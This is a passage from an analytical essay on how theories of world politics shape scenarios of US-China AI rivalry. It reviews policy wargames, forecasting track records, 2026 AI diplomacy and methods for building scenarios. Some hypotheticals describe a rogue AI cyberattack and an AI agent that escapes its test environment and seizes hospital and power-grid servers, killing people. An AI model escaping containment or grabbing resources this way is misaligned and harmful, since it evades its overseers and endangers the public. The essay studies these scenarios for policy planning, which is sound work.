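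Chinese officials' language has since become warmer. According to Pekingnology (2026), they now say that China's rejuvenation and America's effort to become great again can proceed in parallel and reinforce each other. This is consistent with Ren's and Zhao's views, but a government that was behind in AI and wanted time to catch up could also say it.

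## What policy exercises and games show

Policy exercises let researchers study how Washington and Beijing would treat each other by asking people to play them, rather than inferring it from a theory. Players take on official roles, respond to an invented crisis and explain their choices. Unlike the states in a mathematical game, they can misread each other, change their minds or propose something nobody planned for. But the organisers decide who takes part, which moves are allowed and what counts as winning, and each of these decisions can build a theory of world politics into the exercise.

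### Advising the President on AGI

In RAND's two-hour Day After AGI exercises, 10 to 16 people play the heads of American departments and agencies, who meet to advise the President on a crisis set 12 to 18 months ahead. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and the crisis usually gets worse in the second of two turns. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and described the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

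*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Each run had 10 to 16 players, for a total of 60 to 96 people if nobody played twice. Players first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked the government for support.

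The players disagreed about whether to race. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Many players favoured investing more capital, relaxing energy rules or giving AI companies access to classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to check quickly whether a claim to have built AGI was true, and whether any advantage from it would last.

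All the players had the same intelligence about China, so their disagreement came from what they believed about AGI and what they feared most. This fits the argument that an American lead can belong at either end of the coordination axis, depending on its purpose. The exercise doesn't show that these beliefs came before the players' policy preferences, since a player who already wanted to compete with China may have found it easier to believe in a lasting advantage.

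In Robot Insurgency, another scenario in the series, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and at first nobody knows who launched it. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. Players said that an attack by China would be an act of war, and that the United States should move to prevent further Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both.

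In the second turn, the players learned that rogue AI was responsible. By then, a real government might have spent a week preparing for war with the country whose help it needed. In both RAND's Corked Bottle and CFG's Diplomacy, an AI accident leads to cooperation. That outcome depends on governments recognising in time that it was an accident.

### Racing in Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, a game developed by researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, some players represent China. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI risk. The other 38 usually had eight to 12 players. Half of those 38 groups were students or trainees, and the rest included think tanks, AI companies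 and insurers.

Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn covers two years. In a turn, every team describes up to two policy actions in its own words and decides how to spend its research effort. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is roughly equivalent to AGI.

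| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| Governments raced through companies they backed | In most games |
| Governments raced each other directly | In a large minority |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Players used nuclear weapons | In a few games |
| Governments agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together | In a few games |
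| At least one team cheated on such an agreement | Usually |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

The frequencies are only rough. They come from three facilitators, who filled in a report form for 17 of the 43 games.

The last row is striking because the facilitator offered the deploying team the choice to wait in almost every game, and many players already worried about AI safety. The result resembles Tan's model, in which states deploy dangerous AI because they expect a rival to do so anyway. But the players risked only a bad roll of the dice in a game that was about to end. Some teams did pause at an earlier stage, and those games often went better.

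Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best chance of a good outcome comes from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and signing agreements with strong verification. They also want rival states to promise, before anyone builds the most advanced AI, to leave each other's political systems alone. In their games, states that were behind often started a conflict because they feared permanent domination, even when the leader's safety work was good. This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, and the facilitators admit they do not know what would hold the winner to its promise.

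They also noticed that building up armed forces sometimes caused less instability than building up cyber weapons. They suggest this was because everyone could see the armed forces growing, while teams could build cyber weapons in secret. This gives some support to Kreps's view that rivals have less to fear from a race they can observe.

### How the rules carry theory

The two exercises start from different pictures of the state.

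| | Two Moonshots | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Sides with players** | The United States | The United States, China and two companies |
| **What players represent** | Departments and agencies | Whole governments and companies |
| **Can they make a treaty?** | They can recommend one, but nobody can accept it | Yes, and each party gets a secret chance to cheat |
| **What counts as winning?** | Nothing; players only give advice | Gaining military, cyber or political power, though everyone can also lose together |

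In Two Moonshots, the American side is close to Allison's governmental politics model, but China is a single actor that has already decided to race. Players therefore never face a China that prefers to spread existing AI through its economy, as Di recommends. They also cannot learn whether China would accept the understanding some of them wanted.

The win conditions in Intelligence Rising are close to realism. A team that plays well will collect power, as Mearsheimer expects great powers to do, whether or not real leaders want to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, so one side's gain is another's loss. Such rules should produce frequent racing, so racing in the game is weak evidence for realism.

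The treaty rule is more balanced. After teams sign an agreement, the facilitator asks each one privately whether it will comply. Good verification makes cheating harder, as institutionalists would expect. However, teams often negotiate only in the last turns, under time pressure. Keohane's argument depends on cheats losing future cooperation, and a team that cheats just before the game ends has little future cooperation to lose.

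The game's rules also partly explain some findings about China. The American team faces an election every two turns, and it has to pass extra tests if it tries to nationalise a company. These tests represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. The facilitators treat nationalisation as acceptable in China. They then report that China had more success at home in developing safe AI, largely because it could nationalise its companies more easily.

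The players representing the Chinese government and the Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team, although nobody had told them to. Most players came from Europe and North America, so this may reflect what Westerners believe about China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones, and they doubt that confident players were necessarily accurate.

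Who can play also matters. Early versions of Intelligence Rising experimented with other actors, but those that neither did advanced AI research nor directly regulated it had few useful moves. The structured game kept to the leading governments and companies. Taiwan thus appears as a place that China blockades or invades, not as a supplier that can refuse to cooperate with a treaty. Breakwater, a RAND game from April 2026, has only two players, so no third country has its own player.

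### What players reveal

Exercises are good at exposing missing plans. Players in Robot Insurgency discovered they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, or whether the government could shut down only the most dangerous machines. They identified a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. In Intelligence Rising, some players on government teams were still working on misinformation while companies automated jobs on a large scale. A government can act on such findings without knowing how likely the crisis is.

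Exercises can also reveal misunderstandings, especially when players represent their own countries. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a simulation from the 2010s with American and Chinese teams. During a dispute between China and the Philippines, the Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. The Chinese players were alarmed because they thought the carrier was now in an ideal position to attack and harder to hit. An American playing China might have recognised the move as a friendly gesture, in which case the exercise would not have revealed the misunderstanding.

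The misunderstanding fits Jervis's account of weapons that serve both attack and defence. It also fits Wendt's account of gestures, since the Chinese players interpreted the carrier's movement based on what they already believed about the United States. The episode shows this mistake is possible, but one game cannot show how often real officers would make it.

The 43 games of Intelligence Rising cannot show how likely a war over AI is. Even if players attacked in a third of the games, the chance of a real attack would not be a third, because the players volunteered, the facilitators had helped to write the rules, and nobody would die if a decision went wrong. League and Dawson (2026) add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games push players to act, while real governments can often wait.

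The same caution applies to the facilitators' own views. As they ran more games, they became more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept a Chinese victory that left Western countries their autonomy. They may be right, but they judged the players' moves themselves, so the games were not an independent test of their views.

### The same game under different rules

Organisers could test how much a rule matters by changing only that rule. For example, they could compare the current version of Intelligence Rising, in which teams win by gaining power, with one that scores each team only on how safe and prosperous its own people are. If attacks were much rarer in the second version, the usual results would depend heavily on the assumption that states pursue relative gains. Other versions could continue for several turns after the first AGI, divide the Chinese government into agencies,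 or give Taiwan a team.

This would take many games. Suppose the side that is behind attacks in half the games under the present rules and in a quarter under the new ones. Organisers would need about 58 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also have to assign players to the versions at random, to avoid putting all the hawkish players in one version.

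In 2023, the designers of Intelligence Rising added a "policy tree" based on research into how to govern frontier AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games that used it out of their analysis. Comparing games with and without the policy tree might show whether teams reach more agreements when they can see a range of policies. The comparison would be imperfect, because players in the later games also knew more about AI.

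An earlier game about nuclear weapons came much closer to a proper experiment. Its organisers gave 580 players in 115 teams the same crisis, and varied only whether a team could hack its enemy's nuclear command systems and whether its own systems were vulnerable. Overconfidence among teams that could hack the enemy was more dangerous than fear of being hacked. For AI, this would suggest watching the leading country as closely as the frightened one behind it.

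League and Dawson changed the rules of a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. In the first version, the models set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

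In League and Dawson's simulations, changing the balance of weapons had less effect than changing what one side wanted, which is closer to Wendt's view than to Waltz's. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and language models may not behave like officials. An earlier study by Kenneth Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulated crises. Payne's models had specified goals and chose from a menu of moves, while League and Dawson's could do anything they could describe. League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered.

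Organisers could also give the same crisis to players representing a different government. *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that CIGI, a Canadian think tank, held in 2025 with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. If Canadian players given Two Moonshots preferred a deal as often as Americans with the same beliefs about AGI, those beliefs would seem to matter more than the country a player represents. RAND is well placed to run such comparisons, since its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports having held hundreds of Day After simulations, some for international partners.

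## How forecasts from these theories have fared

Unlike players' choices in an invented crisis, forecasts about real events can be checked against what happened, provided the forecaster says clearly what will happen and by when. If one theory of world politics had predicted much better than the others, scenario writers would have a good reason to use it alone to set the ends of the coordination axis.

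### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of political forecasting and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Between the mid-1980s and 2003, he collected more than 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. A typical question asked the expert to give a probability to each of three outcomes, such as a country's defence spending staying the same, rising or falling. Tetlock then checked whether events that an expert rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time, and whether the expert gave higher probabilities to things that happened than to things that didn't.

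On average, the experts did about as well as someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. They did worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. Specialists did no better than well-read people from other fields. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened.

The experts' accuracy varied with how they reasoned, not with their theory of world politics. Realists and institutionalists were about equally accurate, as were liberals and conservatives. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place each expert on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many smaller ones (the names come from an essay by Isaiah Berlin). Foxes predicted better. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions about their own speciality, where their knowledge should have helped them most.

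Tetlock's explanation is that a hedgehog who knows a lot can always find facts that fit the big idea, so knowledge raises confidence more than accuracy. Hedgehogs also changed their minds less after a mistake. They said the predicted event had nearly happened, that it would still happen, or that nobody could have foreseen the shock that prevented it. Foxes had several ideas that suggested different outcomes, which kept their estimates moderate.

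Hedgehogs made bold forecasts, so they sometimes predicted a dramatic change that foxes had thought unlikely, though they also raised many false alarms. A scenario writer who wants to know what is possible rather than what is most likely can still learn from them.

Most AI scenarios extend further into the future than most of Tetlock's questions did. In 2023 he and three colleagues scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Expertise can improve long-range forecasts on some subjects, but nobody knows whether AI agreements are among them.

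### Europe without the Soviet threat

As the Cold War ended, the realist Mearsheimer argued in *Back to the Future* (1990) that crises and even wars would become much more likely in Europe if the superpowers withdrew from the centre of the continent. He expected the United States to leave once the Soviet threat had gone, and thought Germany would have strong reasons to want nuclear weapons. Waltz, another realist, wrote in 1993 that NATO would end within years, though not immediately.

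American troops stayed, although in much smaller numbers. Germany has no nuclear weapons, and NATO grew from 16 members in 1993 to 32 in 2024. The wars in Yugoslavia killed more than 100,000 people, but the great powers did not fight one another over them.

Mearsheimer had used realism to predict that the United States would withdraw too, which weakens any reply that his forecast went untested because only one superpower left. Waltz admitted in 2000 that he had expected NATO to dwindle and disappear. He argued that he had still been right in a basic sense, because the alliance no longer had an enemy to guard against and survived as a way for Washington to control European policy. That may be true, but he offered the explanation after the event, as Tetlock's hedgehogs often did when defending their mistakes. Keohane's view that institutions are easier to maintain than to create fits NATO's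 survival better.

Mearsheimer's *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent* (1993) shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on when it is judged. He thought that Ukraine was unlikely to give its nuclear weapons to Russia, the country it feared most, and that nothing else would reliably deter a Russian attack. He was wrong about the first point, since the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. In 2000 he might have seemed wrong about the danger of an attack too, but Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022.

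### Trade and political change in China

Many American politicians expected trade to make China freer. In 2000 Bill Clinton argued that membership of the World Trade Organization would bring economic freedom to China, and joked that controlling the internet there would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. The economist Henry Rowen made a more precise forecast in 1996, predicting that China would become a democracy around 2015. In 2007 he revised this to "partly free" by 2015 and "free" by 2025, on the scale the American organisation Freedom House uses to rate political rights. Freedom House rated China "not free" in both years, although the Chinese economy had grown quickly, as Rowen expected.

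This is a clear failure for the kind of liberalism that links trade to democracy. It is much weaker evidence against liberal institutionalism, which does not depend on that link. It also does not refute the separate liberal claim that trade discourages war, since China and the United States have not fought. However, nuclear deterrence could explain that equally well.

Realists' forecasts about China were more accurate than their earlier ones about Europe. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer predicted that a richer China would compete with the United States for dominance in Asia. This was one of the best forecasts of the period, though he based it on much the same theory as his forecast about Europe, which was one of the worst.

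Constructivists have made fewer forecasts, partly because they think states can change what they want. In 2003, though, Wendt argued that a world state was inevitable and guessed that it would take 100 to 200 years, so his forecast is unlikely to be tested within the lifetime of anyone alive then.

### Why point prediction fails

Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued in *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000) that these failures should not surprise anyone. They gave several reasons why point prediction, which names a single outcome, works in physics but not in world politics.

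Governments, unlike particles, can change their behavior in response to a theory about them. If leaders read that war is most likely when a rising power catches up with the dominant one, they may take extra care at that moment and make a sound theory look false. Important events also tend to require several unrelated causes at once. A theory might correctly explain why Europe was ready for war in 1914, but the war also needed a trigger, and the assassination in Sarajevo nearly failed. Finally, there are few cases to test theories against, and those cases affect one another. Leaders in the 1930s, for example, remembered the First World War.

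Bernstein and his co-authors think evolutionary biology is a better model than physics for studying international relations. Biologists can explain how species arise without being able to predict the next one. Scholars of world politics could similarly describe several paths that events might take and name the early signs of each.

*Comparing Political Futures*, a review of how political scientists use scenarios, finds that the two sides of this debate are closer than they seem. Prediction works best for a single decision over a short period, as when the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita forecast who would succeed to power in Iran in the 1980s. The sociologist Randall Collins defended theories that predict larger changes, but with a margin of error of decades. That margin would be too wide for AI policy. If a theorist correctly predicted that Washington and Beijing would sign a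 treaty within 30 years, a planner still would not know whether they would sign it before anyone built superintelligence.

The review also cites the political scientist Ofira Seliktar, who argues that so few experts foresaw the Soviet collapse because they worked within unquestioned assumptions that excluded it as a possible outcome. A coordination axis that stops too early leaves out possible outcomes in the same way.

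Theorists who reject point prediction should still give probabilities. A forecaster who gives an event a 30% chance doesn't commit to one outcome, but anyone can score many such estimates against what happened, as Tetlock did.

### Yan Xuetong marks his own work

Yan Xuetong, whose moral realism holds that a leading state gains influence by behaving well, is unusual in having checked his own predictions. In 2013 he published forecasts for the world of 2023, including that the United States and China would be its two superpowers. *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong* (Yan, 2026) extends them by 12 years. According to the introduction to the English translation, he found the 2013 forecasts 82.3% accurate, but the introduction does not explain how he scored them.

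If Yan marked each prediction either right or wrong, that percentage implies at least 62 predictions. It does not measure how hard they were to get right. Someone who had assumed in 2013 that recent trends would continue might also have scored well, since that rule beat most of Tetlock's experts. An outside judge would have to compare Yan's score with that rule's score, and decide what counted as correct before looking at the results.

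Yan now expects an intense arms race between China and the United States by 2035, but little risk of direct war. He argues that rivals of similar strength understand each other better because they adopt similar strategies, and that the Cold War became safer once the superpowers were roughly in balance. He also thinks China and the United States may agree on norms for AI and AGI and then promote them to other countries, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear non-proliferation.

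His claim about war conflicts with power transition theory, so a war between equally powerful states would be strong evidence against his claim. Peace would be weaker evidence for it, because power transition theorists expect only that war is more likely near parity, and nuclear weapons might prevent war anyway.

Much of the forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because Yan says that things "may" happen. A reader of the translation pointed out that the forecast discusses whether Donald Trump will leave office on schedule but not who will lead China in 2035. That is a serious gap, because Yan expects other countries to trust China for the continuity of its foreign policy.

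### AI diplomacy as a partial test

AI diplomacy in 2026 is a more recent test. The expectations in this table were inferred from each theory after the events, so they probably make all three theories look better than real forecasts would have.

| Event | What realists would expect | What liberal institutionalists would expect | What constructivists would expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings between Trump and Xi | Friendly words, while both sides keep their technology controls | Repeated meetings that produce more precise commitments | Warmer language first, and less fear of each other later |
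| AI dialogue and incident channel | A hotline that reveals no secrets | Agreed definitions and regular reports | A channel that works only if each side believes the other's messages |
| Promise on military AI | A promise nobody can check | A promise, then ways to check it | A promise that officials repeat until it becomes a norm |
| Paris Call | The two leading powers stay out | Those with a shared interest join, then add monitoring | Countries with similar values join |
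| UN call for a global framework | The leader resists and weaker states approve | Support, if the framework reduces a shared danger | Support, as governments come to see AI as a common threat |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | China gathers followers | Dissatisfied states build a rival institution | States that share China's view of sovereignty join |

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to set up a separate channel for reporting incidents. When they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they still disagreed over American restrictions on advanced AI chips (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

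The two governments moved from talking about a channel to agreeing on one, which fits institutionalism, while their continuing chip dispute fits realism. Constructivists can point to the warmth between the two leaders, but their governments do not yet share even a name for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called it artificial intelligence when it announced the agreement on a channel in *Urgent* (2026).

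The incident channel does not distinguish between the theories either, because even bitter rivals have reason to want a hotline, but its terms might do so. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. A duty to report accidents would force each government to reveal its own failures, so realists would expect the terms to stay vague, while institutionalists would expect the two governments to define them over time.

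The promise on military AI is vaguer still. After Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes a general appeal by Xi to keep AI under human control but no such agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. If Bessent is right, the promise Biden and Xi made about nuclear weapons in 2024 has outlasted a change of president and grown broader, as constructivists would hope. Realists can again reply that it requires neither country to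 give anything up.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but without deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, which slightly favours realism. The companies' choices are harder to explain with any of the three theories that treats states as single actors. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government did not, while Google and Meta did not sign.

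The two leaders also disagreed publicly about global rules. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, Al Jazeera reported.

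Realists can explain this split, because the country that is behind gains more from rules that bind the leader. Yan can explain it too, because China wins respect by supporting rules that America rejects. The two explanations would lead to different predictions only if the rules limited something that China did better than the United States. Realists would then expect Beijing to lose interest, while on Yan's theory China would have to accept the limits if it wanted to lead.

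### A new organisation in Shanghai

China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the most substantial new institution of 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). By November it had 38 members, and that month China became the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO will have a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out, and any state may join. Its priorities are training, technical cooperation and help for developing countries rather than restrictions on AI development.

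Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plans for WAICO with 14 other AI institutions and agreements. They scored each on its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, minus its emphasis on rights and safety. WAICO scored +2 and the EU's AI Act −2. No existing organisation in their sample combined WAICO's agenda with membership open to any state regardless of its values. However, they scored WAICO before its founding agreement existed, using China's early statements.

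Guey and colleagues call this "competitive regime creation", in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. The idea comes from a 2014 article that Keohane co-wrote, so institutionalists can easily account for WAICO. Realists can call it a way to collect followers, and constructivists can point out that its members share a view of sovereignty.

The membership list gives some support to the forecast Yan summarised in January 2026. He expected Brazil and Russia to side with China; France and Germany to stay fairly neutral; and Japan, India and Britain to lean towards the United States. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members, including Brazil and Russia but none of the other five. This is a weak success, because those leanings were already visible in January and joining requires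 little of a country.

SESEC asks whether WAICO will give its members a real voice or lead them to adopt Chinese standards. The answer could help test the theories against each other. If the council adopted a rule that constrained Chinese companies and Beijing obeyed it, realists would need to explain why.

### How many events a fair test needs

These six events could not settle the dispute, even if each slightly favoured one theory. Suppose realists gave every proposed AI agreement a 20% chance of success and institutionalists gave it 40%. If one of these estimates was right, a neutral observer would need the results of about 30 independent proposals, on average, before the odds favoured that theory by 20 to 1. The events of 2026 are also far from independent, since the same two leaders shaped most of them.

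Tetlock and his colleagues suggested in 2023 that rival schools agree on questions in advance, stake their reputations on the answers and accept the results. On AI diplomacy, realists and institutionalists could each give a probability that Washington and Beijing will publish a definition of an AI incident by the end of 2027, or that both will endorse a UN framework by November 2027, the deadline Guterres proposed.

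## Building scenarios from several theories on purpose

No theory of world politics has forecast well enough for scenario writers to rely on it alone. They can instead write scenarios from several stated theories (multi-theory scenario building). Planners and political scientists already have methods for widening the range of scenarios. None of these methods starts from named theories of world politics, but each offers something that a multi-theory set needs.

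### Five futures for Norway

Between 1998 and 2000, fifteen of Norway's sixteen ministries took part in a project on what the country's public sector might look like in 2030. In *Norway2030*, Øverland, Neumann and colleagues (2020) call their method perspectivist scenario building. Iver Neumann, an international relations scholar, and Erik Øverland presented the method to other scholars in the field in 2004.

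They wrote five scenarios and scored each from 0 to 10 on eight scales. They rejected the two-by-two grid because it ties every scenario to the same two axes, and sets of three because readers tend to take the middle scenario for the sensible compromise. State and market had separate scales, so a future could score high on both. Splitting a coordination axis in the same way would score rivalry and cooperation separately, so a scenario could show two countries with a great deal of both.

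About 70 civil servants worked in four groups, as individuals rather than as representatives of their ministers. They followed these steps:

1. List the actors that can make choices, such as the United States, and the factors that cannot, such as migration. Rank them by importance and likelihood.
2. Write four to six very short futures, or "mini-scenarios", for each one.
3. Combine mini-scenarios into larger pictures, and go back to revise them when a combination exposes a gap.
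4. Give the results, twenty partial scenarios in this case, to a small team that writes the final set.

Participants came up with two or three mini-scenarios easily, but had to think of something new for the fifth. For an AI scenario, a planner could write one mini-scenario for each theory, describing how a realist, an institutionalist and a constructivist would each expect Beijing to behave.

At the start, participants listed events they considered extremely improbable. When the team asked some of the participants again in 2000, they judged 62% of those events probable or extremely probable. Øverland and colleagues treat this as a success, but it may partly show that imagining an event makes it seem likelier. Before the 1976 American election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning, and each group then thought the result it had imagined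 more likely. The Norwegian team also expected Norway to abolish its county authorities by about 2010, and by the end of 2000 thought this would happen much sooner, but the country still has them.

### Drivers, checks and early signs

In *European Security 2030*, Sus and Hadeed (2019) used Multiple Scenario Generation with 21 experts from 12 countries. The experts gave their assumptions and suggested possible drivers of change in a survey. At a two-day workshop in Berlin, they narrowed the drivers to twelve and then to seven, including China's global power and the American role in European security. They described each driver's present state and its two most extreme plausible outcomes. Small groups then built scenarios from different combinations, and the organisers used software to check that no combination contradicted itself.

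Six outside reviewers judged the drafts for plausibility, coherence and originality. The team dropped two drafts and developed the other six, and at least two more experts reviewed each of those.

The method would have missed a theory that all 21 experts shared, because the workshop treated an assumption as "solid" if participants were unlikely to challenge it. The drivers can also leave out something important. None of the six published headlines mentions Russia, although the introduction discusses Russian rearmament. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine less than three years later.

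An earlier project from the same programme used several two-by-two grids instead of one, pairing its drivers in different ways. Sus explains in *Towards the European Union's Foreign Policy 2025* that the method ends with indicators, which are observable events that would show which scenario was starting to happen. AI scenarios seldom include indicators, so readers have little to check the scenarios against. In *Theory-infused and policy-relevant*, Sus and Hadeed (2020) recommend the method to international relations scholars, who they say still hesitate to use scenarios.

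### Scenarios that produce questions

The political scientist Naazneen Barma and colleagues use scenarios to find research topics. In 2006, members of their group presented a scenario in Geneva in which a US financial crisis caused a global recession. They had combined an American housing bubble with trends that seemed unrelated, such as Japanese stagnation and European quarrels over financial rules. According to Oxford University Press' *Scenario analysis and political science*, many of the scholars and policymakers present called the scenario impossible, but the crisis began the following year.

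The group does not claim to have predicted it. Its members value the scenario for the questions it raised, such as whether societies under economic stress are more likely to reject refugees. They run a yearly workshop where doctoral students look for such questions. The Geneva story is good evidence that experts dismiss possibilities too quickly, but it is little evidence of how often the method gets things right, since anyone who writes enough surprising scenarios will sometimes be right.

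### Separate theories or a mixture

Rudra Sil and Peter Katzenstein argue in *Beyond Paradigms* (2010) that scholars should combine causes from several schools to explain a practical problem, instead of defending one school. They call this analytic eclecticism, and Sus thinks scenario writing suits scholars who work this way. An eclectic author might write a scenario in which an AI treaty fails because Washington fears China's relative gains, Beijing feels humiliated by the terms, and a senator needs votes.

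Real events usually have mixed causes like these, so scenarios that combine theories can be more lifelike. But if the treaty fails for three reasons at once, readers cannot tell which assumption led to the failure. An author can avoid this by first deriving one future from each theory and then combining them.

### One accident, five theories

Suppose that in March 2028 an AI agent escapes from an American company's test environment and goes looking for computing power. It takes over servers that run hospitals and power stations in the United States and China, and about 300 people die. Within a week both governments know what happened and that nobody intended it.

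The other facts also stay the same under every theory. The United States is nine months ahead in AI. Even an all-out race would not produce superintelligence before the middle of 2031, and there is no second accident. The two governments still have the AI dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in 2026.

The **realist** version follows Mearsheimer. Beijing has learned that American AI can shut down Chinese power stations, and fears that next time someone will do it on purpose. It proposes a one-year pause. Washington refuses, because China could use the year to catch up in secret. In 2029 both governments put their leading laboratories under military guard and classify most of their safety research. They share only their methods for shutting down escaped agents, because those agents threaten both countries. By 2031 they are still racing, with stronger defences.

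**Liberal institutionalism.** Both governments want to prevent another accident, but each suspects the other of neglecting safety. They begin by agreeing on what counts as an incident and exchanging reports, which risks little. Each checks the other's reports against its own intelligence and finds that the other has been mostly honest. In 2029 they let inspectors check the measures for containing AI agents in the largest data centres. A government that cheated would now lose access to both the other's reports and its data centres. In 2030 they limit the use of AI to do AI research and set up a joint body to hear complaints.

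**Constructivism.** The accident's meaning depends on how the governments respond to it. Suppose the American president phones Beijing within hours and sends engineers to help restart the power stations, without asking for anything in return. Chinese officials take this as a sign of good faith and begin to describe escaped AI as a common enemy. Scientists in both countries refuse to work on agents that can copy themselves, and companies that build them struggle to hire. By 2031 there is still no treaty, but neither government sees the other's data centres as a threat.

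Now suppose Washington says nothing for a week and then says poor security on Chinese servers was to blame. Beijing calls the deaths a national humiliation, and each side reads the other's later moves as hostile. In 2030 China sabotages the American company's data centres, and the United States retaliates.

**Two-level game.** Both leaders want limits, and the accident comes eight months before an American presidential election. Voters are alarmed, so the president agrees to a one-year halt to the riskiest training without asking the Senate. Chinese security officials accept the halt but refuse to admit inspectors. The next president, who takes office in January 2029, wants a permanent treaty. By then voters have other worries, AI companies are lobbying against the treaty, and many senators will not approve one without inspectors. It gets 58 of the 67 votes it needs. The halt lapses and the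 race resumes, although the safety laws Congress passed in 2028 remain.

The **relational theory** version follows Qin. Beijing sends condolences and proposes monthly meetings. The Americans ask for inspectors. Chinese officials neither accept nor refuse, and suggest a working group in Singapore that other Asian countries can join. The meetings produce no agreement, but neither government wants to be the first to stop attending. Engineers who have met many times start to warn each other about flaws in their systems. By 2031 both countries are building AI as fast as before, but with fewer surprises.

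| Theory | Place on the coordination axis by 2031 | Early sign that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| **Realism** | Managed rivalry, near open conflict | Both governments classify what they learned and spend more on advanced AI |
| **Liberal institutionalism** | Between managed rivalry and a binding treaty | One government reports a failure that the other did not know about |
| **Constructivism, after help** | No clear place: restraint without a treaty | Officials stop calling the other country a threat before any deal exists |
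| **Constructivism, after blame** | Open conflict | Officials who know it was an accident start to call it an attack |
| **Two-level game** | Closer to a treaty in 2028, then back to managed rivalry | The American offer changes after a vote at home, though nothing has changed in China |
| **Relational theory** | Managed rivalry, with less risk of a crisis | Fruitless meetings continue on schedule through a quarrel over something else |

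An author could mix these futures. For example, the exchange of accident reports in the institutionalist future needs no treaty, so it could survive the failed Senate vote. The two countries would then compete without limits but still tell each other about accidents.

### What a single-theory grid leaves out

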